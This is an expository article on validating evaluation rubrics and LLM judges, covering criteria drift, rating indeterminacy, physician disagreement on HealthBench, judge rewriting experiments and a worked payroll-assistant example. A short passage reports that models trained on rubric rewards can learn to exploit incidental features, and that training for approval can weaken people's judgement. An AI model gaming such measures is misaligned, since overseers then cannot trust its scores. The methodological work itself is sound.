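Some of the later criteria corrected the answers. When one answer recommended a paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian added a criterion that excluded both. Other criteria described what an answer already did. After one answer opened by calling a cereal a poor choice, a dietitian required answers to give that verdict "right away". Experts, lay users and language models all came to focus on features of the answers they were shown. The language models did this most, adding no criteria about missing or incorrect content, although they were 2024 models given minimal instructions.

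Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is real drift or overfitting, which means fitting the criteria so closely to a few examples that they work badly on new ones, but their design can't separate the two. The study also had no group that spent the second round thinking without reading any answers, so some of the new criteria may simply have come from more thought.

*Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a tool that derives criteria from a wider sample of records. A language model compares many records in pairs, and Attune draws the criteria from the reasons the model gives. Eight experts in fields such as medicine and law mostly accepted the criteria quickly and rarely returned to them. One who was scoring essays said that without such a list it is "easy to be harsh for the first couple essays". Criteria based on many records may need less revision,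 or people may just accept a plausible list.

The experts also had few grades of their own to check the scores against. Each graded only three to eight records, mostly ones where they disagreed with Attune, and then used these to correct it. Even if five records were chosen at random, a system that agrees with the expert only 55% of the time would match the expert's grades on all five about one time in 20.

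Researchers have automated some of the revising. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) describes a language model that uses experts' comments on a text to update a rubric, by adding missing concerns, splitting broad criteria and merging redundant ones. *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation Using an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) measures the effect of experts' edits to draft rubrics for code patches. With the edited rubrics, the LLM judge accepted 93% of the valid patches, up from 66%, and the share of accepted patches that were valid rose from 60% to 65%. The experts had removed requirements that a patch resemble the reference solution. Loosening a criterion can therefore make a measure more valid, as it would for the overly strict tests in SWE-Bench Pro.

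### The objection that agreement is circular

If people write their criteria after reading a model's outputs, a high score may mean only that the criteria describe that model. Suppose the payroll team reads 50 answers from its assistant, writes down what it likes about them, and finds that the assistant meets 90% of the criteria. That result is unsurprising, because the criteria came from the assistant's own answers. A competing model with a different but equally helpful style would probably score lower.

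A team under pressure to release also has a reason to relax a criterion, since that is usually quicker than improving the product. Something similar happens in older kinds of machine learning. For *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues interviewed 15 data scientists who build predictive models in education and healthcare. The data scientists wanted a target that validly measured something like a patient's need for care, but that a model could also predict. If a target proved too hard to predict, they might swap it for another. This can be sensible, because a prediction no better than a guess is useless. But high accuracy on the new target doesn't show that the model can predict what the team originally cared about.

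Freezing the criteria in advance would keep grading from changing them, but it would do more harm than good, because the team could never add a criterion for a fault it hadn't foreseen. It is harder to revise the criteria in response to the outputs they measure and still have a useful standard.

### How thermometers came to correct the hand

The people who developed thermometers had to solve this problem without a trusted thermometer to check theirs against. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes, summarizes the philosopher Hasok Chang's book about them, which has the same title.

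They faced the coordination problem, which is how to connect a quantity that nobody can observe directly with something that people can observe. Inferring temperature from the height of a mercury column requires a law that relates the two, and testing that law seems to require already knowing the temperature. The notes from NYU give an example with three thermometers that all read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water. When the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one 26. Nobody can tell from these readings which is right. The payroll team is in the same position, since it can see the judge's marks but not helpfulness itself.

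People first judged temperature by how warm things felt. They could accept the first instruments, thermoscopes, because the liquid rose when things felt hotter. A thermoscope shows only which of two things is warmer, without giving a number. Chang requires only "sufficient agreement" between a new standard and the old one, so the new one may contradict the old in places.

People could then use the thermoscope to correct the sensations that had justified it. If someone keeps one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A thermoscope gives the same reading throughout the water, and people trust it in this case because their hands give conflicting sensations.

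Putting numbers on a thermometer required fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman marked thermometers by his own standards. Proposals for fixed points included melting butter, deep cellars and the hottest water a still hand could endure. Even boiling water was unreliable. The chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that it boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and 100.0°C in a metal one. Scientists came to prefer the steam above the water because its temperature varied less.

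Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People build each stage of knowledge on the one before, to serve their aims better. They don't need a perfect foundation to begin, and a later stage can correct an earlier one.

In the 1840s the physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare types of thermometer without relying on a theory of heat. He reasoned that if a type is accurate, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other, a requirement he called comparability. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354.0°C. Air thermometers containing air at different densities stayed within 0.3°C of each other up to about 340°C.

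Passing this test doesn't prove that an instrument is right. Two types of instrument could each be consistent and still disagree, and a thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3°C at about 320°C. But an instrument could fail the test, and the result didn't depend on how warm anything felt.

This history is a partial answer to the objection. Criteria can start as a description of what a reviewer likes and change as she reads, as long as someone then tests the revised criteria in a way they were not designed to pass. Checking that they agree with the grades that led to the revision does not count as such a test.

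*Sensory Measurements* (Chang and Barwich, 2015) extends the argument to tests of people's sense of smell, especially in research that links its decline to neurodegenerative disorders. This case is closer to judging text, because the instrument is a person's nose. Chang and Barwich consider these tests real measurements and think epistemic iteration addresses their problems as it does those of physical measurements. They also separate coordination from standardization, which is roughly the task of getting everyone to measure in the same way. The distinction resembles the one between validity and reliability.

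### Where the comparison with temperature fails

Regnault's test assumes that a physical property has only one value in a given situation, but quality often has more than one. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study wanted the hospital chatbot to get straight to the point without saying it was sorry the patient felt unwell, while two others valued such remarks as a sign of empathy. Lukewarm water has one temperature even when it feels different to each hand, but neither side is mistaken about the chatbot, so the hospital has to decide whose preference it should serve.

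Comparing scores still makes sense when one person grades the same output twice. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 scientists rate a human-written research idea twice, typically about three weeks apart. The scientists didn't know that an idea would be repeated. The reliability of their overall ratings was only 0.59. On average they rated the idea 0.44 points higher the second time on a 0–10 scale, though this could be chance (95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01). The weight they gave to qualities such as originality and clarity didn't change detectably, so their priorities seem to have been steadier than their scores.

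Between the two rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI system to choose ideas that matched the scientists' first ratings. Its new choices scored 0.29 points higher than its old ones. After the researchers subtracted the change in each scientist's rating of the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. The adjustment may still have helped, since the interval includes a gain of 0.29, but without the repeated idea the researchers could have reported an improvement that their data didn't support.

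The comparison to a thermometer also fails because models, unlike water, adapt to the measurement when developers train them to score well. *Rubrics on Trial* (2026) notes that rubrics now supply rewards in training as well as scores in evaluation. *Open Rubric System* (2026) mentions a method that keeps drawing new criteria from comparisons of the model's current responses. This may catch new faults, but criteria derived from chosen and rejected examples can also reflect accidental differences between them. If the chosen answers happen to contain more lists, a preference for lists may become a criterion, and the model will then learn to write more lists.

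Agreeing well enough with human impressions is therefore a weaker reason to trust a rubric than it was to trust a thermometer. Training a model to win people's approval can make them worse at judging its output, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment. Adding more LLM judges doesn't solve this, because they can agree with each other and still disagree with people (*EvalSafetyGap*, 2026).

### Safeguards against circular criteria

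Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before they see any outputs and then review outputs for errors and omissions. Nobody has yet tested this workflow, but it takes little effort and gives the team a record of what it wanted before the model's outputs influenced it. The team should then date each change to the criteria and note which output prompted it, why the team made it, and whether the current model passes more often as a result. The team should loosen a criterion only for reasons that concern users. For example, it could stop requiring a menu's name because customers find the menu without help, but not because the model keeps omitting it.

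Each score should also carry the date of the criteria behind it, because a standard can easily change unnoticed. In one test in *Who Drifted* (2026), researchers gave a judge stricter instructions, including to choose the lower score in borderline cases. The scale still ran from 0 to 4, so a team that looked only at the scores could have concluded that its product had got worse.

Regrading old outputs separates a change in the model from a change in the standard. Suppose the payroll team scored 70% in March and 82% in June, after changing both the assistant and the criteria. It had kept the March answers, so it can apply both sets of criteria to both versions:

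| Version | March criteria | June criteria |
|---|---|---|
| March assistant | 70% | 79% |
| June assistant | 72% | 82% |

Most of the 12-point rise came from the change in criteria. The assistant improved by only two or three points, which could easily be chance with 400 independent answers per version. If the June assistant had scored higher than the earlier version under the June criteria but lower under the March ones, the team would have to justify the revised criteria before claiming any progress.

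When people do the regrading, they should see old and new answers mixed together without dates. The stored answers then serve as a fixed reference, but their correctness can change even though their text doesn't. An answer that gave the right tax rate in March may be wrong in June, and the team should remove it from the comparison.

A team can guard against overfitting by revising its criteria on one set of graded outputs and testing them on another that nobody consulted during the revision. This matters most when the graded sample is small and a tool selects from many candidate checks. Shankar and colleagues gave EvalGen 16 graded outputs per task when they compared it with SPADE. If ten checks passed or failed 16 outputs at random, the best of them would match about 11 of the grades on average, but on new outputs it would match only half on average.

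Someone should grade the held-out answers without knowing how the revised criteria score them, and the team should keep the answers and their grades out of the model's training data. The team needs to replace a held-out answer once it has used that answer to revise a criterion. It also needs new answers whenever the model changes, because a new model may make mistakes that the old answers don't contain.

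A revised criterion also has no effect if the judge doesn't apply it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested this by reversing the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations without changing the answers. The judge should then have reversed every verdict, but it did so for only 16.8% of the answers from one model and 32.2% of those from another. A language model wrote the reversed criteria and the researchers checked them only by hand, so some may have been faulty, but that probably doesn't explain such low figures. A team can run the same test on a few dozen answers after each important edit to its criteria.

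The payroll team can also check its criteria against an outcome that neither the reviewer nor the judge decides, such as whether customers complete their payroll run without asking again. If answers that pass the June criteria lead to fewer repeat questions than answers that pass the March criteria, the revision probably improved the measure. If they don't, the reviewer may just have got used to the assistant.

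## Checking an automated judge against experts who disagree

Once the payroll team has revised its criteria, it wants an LLM judge to apply them to thousands of answers. To check the judge, the team has its best reviewer and a payroll accountant each grade the same 200 answers. The two graders disagree on 40. The judge will contradict one of them on each of those 40, so the team can't count the judge's mistakes until it decides what the judge should match.

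Teams usually combine the experts' ratings of each output into a single label, for instance by majority vote, and count how often the judge gives the same label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that this can lead a team to choose the wrong judge.

### When more than one rating is reasonable

Suppose a customer asks which form to file for a departing employee, and the assistant replies that it depends on why the employee is leaving. A reviewer who must mark this answer as evasive or not evasive may find both marks defensible. She may not know whether the customer had already given the reason, or the criterion may not cover answers that are correct but noncommittal. Guerdan and colleagues call this rating indeterminacy. It differs from disagreement between experts because a single rater can face it.

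Most rating forms hide the condition because they make the rater pick one option, which is known as forced choice. The alternative is to ask for a response set, meaning every rating that the rater considers reasonable. For a yes/no question, let a be the share of raters who accept only "yes", b the share who accept both answers, and f the fraction of the second group who pick "yes" when forced. Then:

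share who choose "yes" = a + f × b

share who accept "yes" = a + b

When raters must choose one answer, their choices don't show how many would have accepted either. If 35% choose "yes", it could be that 35% accept only "yes" and nobody accepts both, or that 20% accept only "yes" and 30% accept both, half of whom pick "yes". Guerdan and colleagues prove that, in their model, forced choices determine which answers raters consider reasonable only if the form has an option for every combination of answers. A yes/no form would need a "maybe" option, with an instruction to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable.

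The missing information can change which judge looks best. In this example, the team has run two judges many times on the same answer, asking whether it is evasive:

| Rater | Accepts only "yes" | Accepts only "no" | Accepts both | Chooses "yes" when forced | Accepts "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 50% | 30% | 35% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Judge B | 35% | 65% | 0% | 35% | 35% |

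Judge B reproduces the experts' forced choices exactly, so it would score higher in the usual comparison. Judge A accepts the same ratings as the experts but always picks "yes" when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable. If the team wants to hold back any answer that at least half its experts could reasonably call evasive, only Judge A makes the right decision.

Guerdan and colleagues tested how much this matters on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, factual consistency and the quality of summaries, with nine commercial language models as judges. They asked the models for both forced choices and response sets. The models resolved indeterminate cases very differently. When one model chose "not fluent" for a summary, it would also have accepted "fluent" about 10% of the time, while another would have done so 53% of the time.

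A judge chosen by its forced-choice agreement with people performed up to 31% worse than one chosen by response sets. In an earlier version of the paper, with eight judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced choice on the toxicity task and Mistral Small ranked seventh, but Mistral Small best reproduced the decisions that followed from people's response sets.

Those human response sets were modelled, however, because the existing datasets contained only forced choices. The researchers assumed various rates at which people who chose one answer would also have accepted the other, using the range they had measured in the models. Response sets also had a built-in advantage, because the researchers used them to define the decisions the judges were supposed to reproduce. The size of the loss is therefore uncertain, but the argument that forced choices omit something a team may need doesn't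 depend on it. A team that wants the answer most people would pick if forced to choose should measure forced choices.

Adding a well-defined "maybe" option is the easiest remedy. A team that already has forced-choice ratings can collect both forced-choice and response-set ratings for a small subset of items. In the simulations, 100 items rated both ways were enough to choose a judge almost as well as with complete response sets.

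### What physicians disagree about

Response sets don't show why two experts chose different ratings. If the accountant overlooked a sentence, the judge should match his corrected rating. If he and the reviewer read the criterion differently, or each guessed at a fact missing from the conversation, the team should fix the criterion or the test item before concluding that the judge is wrong. If the accountant wants every exception listed while the reviewer wants an answer a customer can act on, the team has to decide which standard the judge should apply.

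HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations that OpenAI published in 2025, has enough ratings for researchers to look for such causes. In 29,511 cases, each a combination of a conversation, a chatbot's response and a criterion, physicians marked whether the response met the criterion. The benchmark includes 60,896 of these marks from 186 physicians. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases and marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, so their chance-corrected agreement was just under 0.4.

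Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, tested several explanations:

| Possible cause of disagreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Some physicians are stricter than others | Explains 2.4% of the variation in marks |
| Some criteria cause more disagreement | Explains 3.6–6.9% of the variation in disagreement |
| Some medical specialties cause more disagreement | No two of 26 specialties differed significantly |
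| The criterion asks for a value judgement | Small effect; the wording model explains about 1% |
| The conversation is ambiguous or lacks information | 28.0% disagreement, against 13.2% without uncertainty |
| Medicine has no settled answer | 13.4% disagreement, against 13.2% without uncertainty |

The last two rows use labels that physicians had assigned to the conversations in a separate process. Real medical uncertainty made no difference, which may be because two physicians who know that the evidence is mixed can easily agree on whether a response said so. But if the conversation doesn't give the patient's age, one physician may imagine a child and the other an adult, and they will judge the same advice differently.

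A team can probably reduce disagreement slightly by supplying missing facts, but the uncertainty labels explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the criteria, which may have been harder to apply in conversations that lacked information.

Borgohain and Mariathas attribute 81.8% of the variation in marks to the individual case and interpret it as noise in the physicians' judgement. That figure overstates the noise, because their statistical model has no term for whether a response met the criterion. If one response meets it and another doesn't, the marks vary even when every physician agrees. A better estimate comes from how often two physicians disagreed about the same case, which was about 22% of the time. For yes/no marks, the variance due to disagreement is half that rate, or 0.11. The total variance was 0.18, so disagreement accounts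 for about 60% of it.

Nobody knows how much of this was error, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who re-examined biopsies with borderline abnormalities repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time. If physicians are as inconsistent about chatbot responses, much of the disagreement between them may come from marks they would not give again. The payroll team can easily check its own experts for this by having each of them re-mark 30 answers a few weeks later.

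### How closely a judge could match the experts

On HealthBench, GPT-4.1 as a judge agreed with physicians about as often as the physicians agreed with each other. Borgohain and Mariathas take this as a sign that the judge is close to the limit set by the physicians' disagreement. But a judge can sometimes agree with experts more often than they agree with each other.

Suppose that two physicians picked at random agree on 78% of cases. If every case divides physicians 87 to 13, a judge that always sides with the majority will agree with a randomly chosen physician 87% of the time. But if physicians split evenly on 44% of the cases and are unanimous on the rest, no judge can do better than 78%. A judge that reaches 78% could therefore improve by 9 percentage points in the first situation but is already at the maximum in the second.

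Most HealthBench cases have only two marks, which can't distinguish these situations. For this purpose, having ten experts grade 50 answers is more useful than having two experts grade 250, although both take 500 marks. With ten marks per answer, the team can see which answers have a clear majority and test the judge on those separately.

Matching a typical physician's agreement rate also doesn't make a judge a safe replacement for a group of physicians. The physicians' individual habits partly cancel out across thousands of marks, but a single judge that misreads one criterion will probably misread it every time.

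### Rewriting the clauses that judges dispute

One way to avoid the expense of experts is to use several LLM judges, treat their disagreements as a sign that the rubric is unclear, and repair the rubric without consulting anyone. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this method in October 2026 with five judges: Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

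They used three datasets that already had human ratings: 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 items from HealthBench, and 360 replies from USR Topical-Chat, a set of conversations. They set aside a fifth of each dataset for revising the rubrics and tested the results on the rest. The procedure worked as follows:

1. A language model, Opus 5.5, split the SummEval and USR rubrics into single clauses. HealthBench's 34 criteria served as they were, which made 75 clauses in all.
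2. All five judges applied every clause to the items set aside for revision and gave reasons. Han and Kim ranked the clauses by how often pairs of judges gave different verdicts.
3. For each quality that a dataset measures, they selected up to half of its clauses, and at most five, starting with the most disputed.
4. Opus 5.5 rewrote each selected clause after seeing the disputed items and the judges' reasons. Where the judges had unanimously passed some items and failed others, it attached up to two pairs of these as examples.
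5. The judges scored the test items with the revised rubric.

Han and Kim used the human ratings only to evaluate the result. As a control, they applied the same rewriting to an equal number of clauses (23) drawn at random from those not selected. Without this control, they could not have known whether choosing the disputed clauses mattered or whether rewriting any clauses would have had the same effect.

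The table shows how rewriting the disputed clauses changed agreement, with 95% confidence intervals. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among the judges. Agreement with people is a rank correlation for SummEval and USR, and macro F1 for HealthBench, which gives equal weight to how well the judges identify passes and failures.

| Dataset | Among judges, compared with original rubric | Among judges, compared with random clauses | With people, compared with original rubric |
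|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, the judges agreed with each other clearly more than before (alpha rose from 0.577 to 0.646), but their agreement with the experts didn't detectably change. The interval makes a useful gain unlikely, though it doesn't rule out an effect. Even at its upper end, 0.021, the judges would rank only about one more pair of summaries in a hundred the way the experts do.

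The other two datasets showed no effect that met the standard Han and Kim had set in advance. On HealthBench, the drop in agreement with physicians was no longer significant after they corrected for nine comparisons. HealthBench was also a weak test, because the five rewritten criteria applied to only 15% of the test items. If alpha had risen on those items by as much as it did on SummEval, overall alpha would have risen by only about 0.01.

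The SummEval result most likely arose because the judges' disagreements showed which clauses were ambiguous, but not which meaning the experts intended. Suppose the payroll rubric requires an answer to "name the right menu". Some judges accept "Settings", while others require the full path to the page. A language model rewrites the clause to require the full path, and all five judges then agree. But if the reviewer had always accepted "Settings", the judges now agree on the wrong criterion.

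Different judges can also make the same plain error. A response meets one HealthBench criterion only if it does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary check, Han and Kim gave the judges a response that was nothing but such a question. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response should fail, then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, from a different company, also marked it as met.

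Rewriting random clauses left the judges' agreement with each other almost unchanged at 0.572. But on all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after random clauses were rewritten than after disputed ones were. None of these differences was conclusive, though the SummEval difference came close (0.022, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.043). If the pattern is real, a team that picks the rubric with the highest agreement among judges may pick one that matches people less well.

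The control clauses were less disputed to begin with, so rewriting them had less room to raise agreement. But rewriting the whole SummEval rubric without any information about the disputes didn't raise it either, so showing the editor the disputed items probably did matter. The experiment was also limited because the editor and three of the judges were Claude models, which may interpret a clause in similar ways, and because each clause was rewritten only once.

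Disagreement among judges can also be used to revise the criteria. Han and Kim cite CalibratedRubric, a method that drops criteria judges apply inconsistently. It raised agreement with human labels. Dropping a minor criterion is reasonable, but if judges disagree about whether an answer would make a customer underpay tax, the team needs a better test of that criterion rather than to remove it.

### Edits that bring a judge closer to people

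Some changes to a rubric do improve a judge's agreement with people. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared several such changes on grading school essays and on checking whether a model's output followed its instructions. The human raters had used the original rubrics, and only the judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, received edited ones. The table shows the rank correlation between judge and human ratings for one essay criterion, word choice, and for the instruction-following task.

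| Task and rubric given to the judge | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Word choice: all criteria in one request | 0.439 | 0.527 |
| Word choice: one request per criterion | 0.452 | 0.547 |
| Word choice: one request per criterion, with examples and context | 0.554 | 0.507 |
| Instructions: all questions in one request | 0.167 | 0.166 |
| Instructions: one request per question | 0.464 | 0.445 |
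| Instructions: one request per question, with examples and context | 0.471 | 0.426 |

Asking about one criterion at a time helped in most comparisons, and by far the most when the judges checked instructions. When they answered all the questions at once, they answered "yes" too often, possibly because an early verdict influences later ones, as it can with people.

Examples and context helped GPT-4o with essays but helped it little with instructions, and they made Llama significantly worse at judging word choice. The instruction examples may have been less useful because they came with different questions from those the judge had to answer. A team should therefore test an edit on the judge it uses, and repeat the test when it changes the judge. Both models are now old, so the direction of each effect may differ for current ones.

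The essay examples came with scores from human graders, while Han and Kim's examples came with the unanimous verdicts of other judges. The essay examples therefore contained information about the human standard, which may explain why they could improve agreement with people. Nobody has compared the two kinds of example directly, and the experiments also differed in their tasks and models. But the payroll team can act on the idea with little effort. It can use the judges' disagreements to find the unclear clauses, then ask the reviewer what each clause should mean and attach a few answers she has graded.

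Splitting a broad judgement into smaller questions does not always bring an automated judge closer to human ratings. When GPT-4o gave each output a single overall rating for how well it followed instructions, the correlation with people's ratings was 0.536, higher than for any version with separate questions. Huynh and colleagues suggest this was partly because they scored outputs by the share of "yes" answers, which gives a trivial instruction the same weight as an essential one.

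Editing a rubric can also harm a judge's verdicts on inputs the team isn't checking. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that edits which preserve a rubric's criteria and pass the standard checks can still shift a judge's preferences on other kinds of input. It is not known how often this happens in ordinary editing, but because it can happen, a good result on one benchmark is weak evidence about the judge's verdicts on other inputs.

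### Evidence that a judge has converged with the experts

Evidence that judges have converged with the experts must come from their agreement with experts on held-out answers, which the editing model must not have seen either. Closer agreement among the judges themselves, as on SummEval, does not show this convergence.

The team should also break the result down by type of input. Suppose the payroll team edits its rubric and compares the old and new versions of the judge with the experts' agreed verdicts on 180 new answers:

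| Subject of the question | Old rubric: judge matches experts | New rubric: judge matches experts |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates | 48 of 60 | 55 of 60 |
| Overtime | 49 of 60 | 54 of 60 |
| Departing employees | 51 of 60 | 42 of 60 |
| All | 148 of 180 | 151 of 180 |

The judge appears slightly better overall, but it has become worse on questions about departing employees. If ten of its verdicts on that subject became wrong and one became right, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The team should find out what went wrong before adopting the new rubric, or keep the old one for that subject.

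Results for each criterion matter because a judge can reach the right overall verdict for the wrong reason. It might fail an answer for being too long when the experts failed it for a wrong tax rate. The judge would then pass a short answer with the same error. The experts therefore need to grade each criterion separately.

This kind of checking requires many ratings. With 50 answers and an agreement rate of 80%, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Four criteria and five types of question make 20 combinations, so 50 answers for each would come to 1,000. Few teams can rate that many for every edit. They can start with the combinations where a wrong verdict would do the most damage and accept rougher figures for the rest.

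Each figure for the judge's agreement with an expert also needs the experts' agreement with each other beside it. If the reviewer and the accountant agree on 95% of answers about tax rates but only 70% of judgements about tone, a judge that agrees with each of them 75% of the time is doing badly on tax rates and well on tone. Huynh and colleagues found that judges checking instructions usually matched people significantly better on outputs where all three human raters had agreed, so a test set with few disputed answers will make the judge look better than it is.

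For the answers the experts disagree on, the team can count how often the judge agrees with each expert. If it agrees with the accountant on 36 of the 40, it is applying his standard almost every time. That may be what the team wants for tax questions, where a missing exception could cost a customer money. If the reviewer's standard is the right one for everything else, the team has to write that into the rubric and test the judge again on new answers.

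## Settling a disagreement step by step

In an invented example, the payroll company also uses a language model to summarize long support cases, so a colleague can take over a case without reading all of it. Version A is in use, and version B may replace it. Both have summarized the same 500 cases. An LLM judge passes 80% of A's summaries and 84% of B's, but the lead reviewer has read some of each and says B is worse.

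The disagreement could come from noise in the score, bias in the practitioner's impression, or another of the usual causes. The team can check these one at a time, starting with the easiest, and stop once no further result would change its decision.

### Checking for noise

The 500 cases are a sample of all the cases the tool will meet, so another 500 would give slightly different pass rates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a pass rate p on n cases as √(p(1 − p)/n). That is 1.79 points for A and 1.64 for B. For the gap between them:

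standard error = √(1.79² + 1.64²) = 2.43 points

95% interval = 4 ± 1.96 × 2.43, or about −0.8 to 8.8 points

On this calculation the versions could be equally good. But the calculation treats the two sets of summaries as if they came from different cases. Some cases are hard for both versions, and comparing the versions case by case removes that shared difficulty. Suppose the judge passes only B's summary on 50 cases, only A's on 30, and gives both the same verdict on the other 420. The verdicts then differ on 16% of cases, and:

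paired standard error = √((0.16 − 0.04²)/500) = 1.78 points

The interval narrows to between 0.5 and 7.5 points, which excludes zero. Miller recommends pairing wherever possible, since it requires nothing extra when both versions have answered the same questions. Pairing also reduces the number of cases a team needs. For an 80% chance of detecting a true 4-point gap, this team would need nearly 800 cases with pairing and more than 1,400 per version without it.

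The interval can still be too narrow. If many of the cases come from a few customers, they resemble each other and contain less information than 500 unrelated ones. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading-comprehension test, where several questions concern the same passage. The model may also write a different summary each time. *evalci* (2026), which describes a statistics library for evaluations, notes that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. A simple precaution is to run version A twice and compare the results, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) does with two samples from the same model. If the two runs of A differ by 4 points, the gap between A and B means little.

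If the gap remains after these checks, the judge really does pass B more often. But it may be consistently missing one of B's faults, and testing more cases wouldn't correct that.

### Comparing the versions blind

The team also needs to check the reviewer's impression, because she knew which version she was reading. They draw 100 of the 500 cases at random, so that she can't rely on the ones she remembers. A colleague removes the version names and flips a coin to decide which summary comes first. For each pair, she picks the summary she would rather have if she were taking over the case.

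She picks A in 62 of the 100 pairs. If she had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time. So her preference probably doesn't come from the label, though it may be slight, since the 95% interval for how often she prefers A runs from about 52% to 71%.

She may recognize B by its style even with its name removed. The team can ask her afterwards to guess which version wrote each summary in 20 of the pairs. If she gets 19 right, the comparison wasn't blind. A second experienced reader should judge the same pairs so the team can find out whether the preference is hers alone.

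An even split would have been weak evidence against her. If she truly preferred A 55% of the time, a test with 100 pairs would reach significance only about one time in seven.

### Reading and counting the failures

The judge favours B and the reviewer favours A, and neither result looks like chance. To find out why, someone has to read the summaries that went wrong. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, call this error analysis and consider it the most important part of evaluation. Their procedure has four steps:

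1. Collect records that represent real use.
2. Have an expert in the subject read them and note in plain words what went wrong. At first it is enough to note the earliest fault in each record, since one error often causes others.
3. Group similar notes into categories and count them.
4. Keep reading until new records stop adding categories or changing the existing ones. A varied pool of about 100 records is a reasonable guide.

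The expert first annotates at least 30 records alone. An AI agent can then search the rest for similar faults, and the expert accepts or rejects what it finds. Husain warns against writing a rubric before looking at any data (*Automating Error Analysis*, 2026). A team can still list its expectations beforehand, as long as it doesn't build the judge on that list alone.

The payroll reviewer reads the 200 summaries from the blind comparison next to the original cases, still without knowing which version wrote each one or seeing the judge's verdicts. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually went along with it, even when it was wrong. One of her notes reads "says we sent the refund, but Tom only promised to ask for it". Because grading tends to change the grader's criteria, she goes back over her first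 30 marks at the end. She also flags any summary she could reasonably pass or fail, and the team settles those before counting.

| First fault she noted | A's summaries | Of these, passed by judge | B's summaries | Of these, passed by judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a promised action as done | 2 | 2 | 11 | 10 |
| Omits something the colleague needs | 10 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Gives a wrong name, date or amount | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
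| Is hard to follow | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| All faulty summaries | 20 | 4 | 24 | 12 |

The judge and the reviewer were each partly right. B leaves out less, and the judge's rubric rewards covering the main points. But B also reports promises as completed actions, an error that the rubric doesn't mention and the judge almost never catches. A colleague who relies on such a summary will tell a customer that the money is on its way when nobody has sent it.

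These counts don't yet prove that B is worse in this respect. The reviewer found the category in the same summaries that she then counted, and when there are several categories, one may differ between the systems by chance. The team should confirm the difference on new cases.

It should also read the summaries that the judge failed and the reviewer accepted, four for each version. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. A researcher then found several faults in the grading, including that the grader had rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After Anthropic fixed the faults and gave the model a less restrictive set-up, the score was 95%. Anthropic's rule is not to take a score at face value until someone has read some of the transcripts.

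### Correcting the score for the judge's errors

The reviewer's marks also make it possible to correct the judge's pass rates. A judge's sensitivity is the share of good summaries it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad ones it fails. The sensitivity is about 0.95 for both versions, but the specificity is 16/20 = 0.80 for A and 12/24 = 0.50 for B.

The judge passes most of the good summaries and some of the bad ones, so:

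observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for LLM judges:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A: (0.80 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%

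B: (0.84 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.34 / 0.45 ≈ 76%

The correction leaves A's score unchanged and moves B from 4 points ahead to about 4 points behind. A specificity of 0.50 is not unusually bad. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about students' faulty programs, and the judges recognized more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

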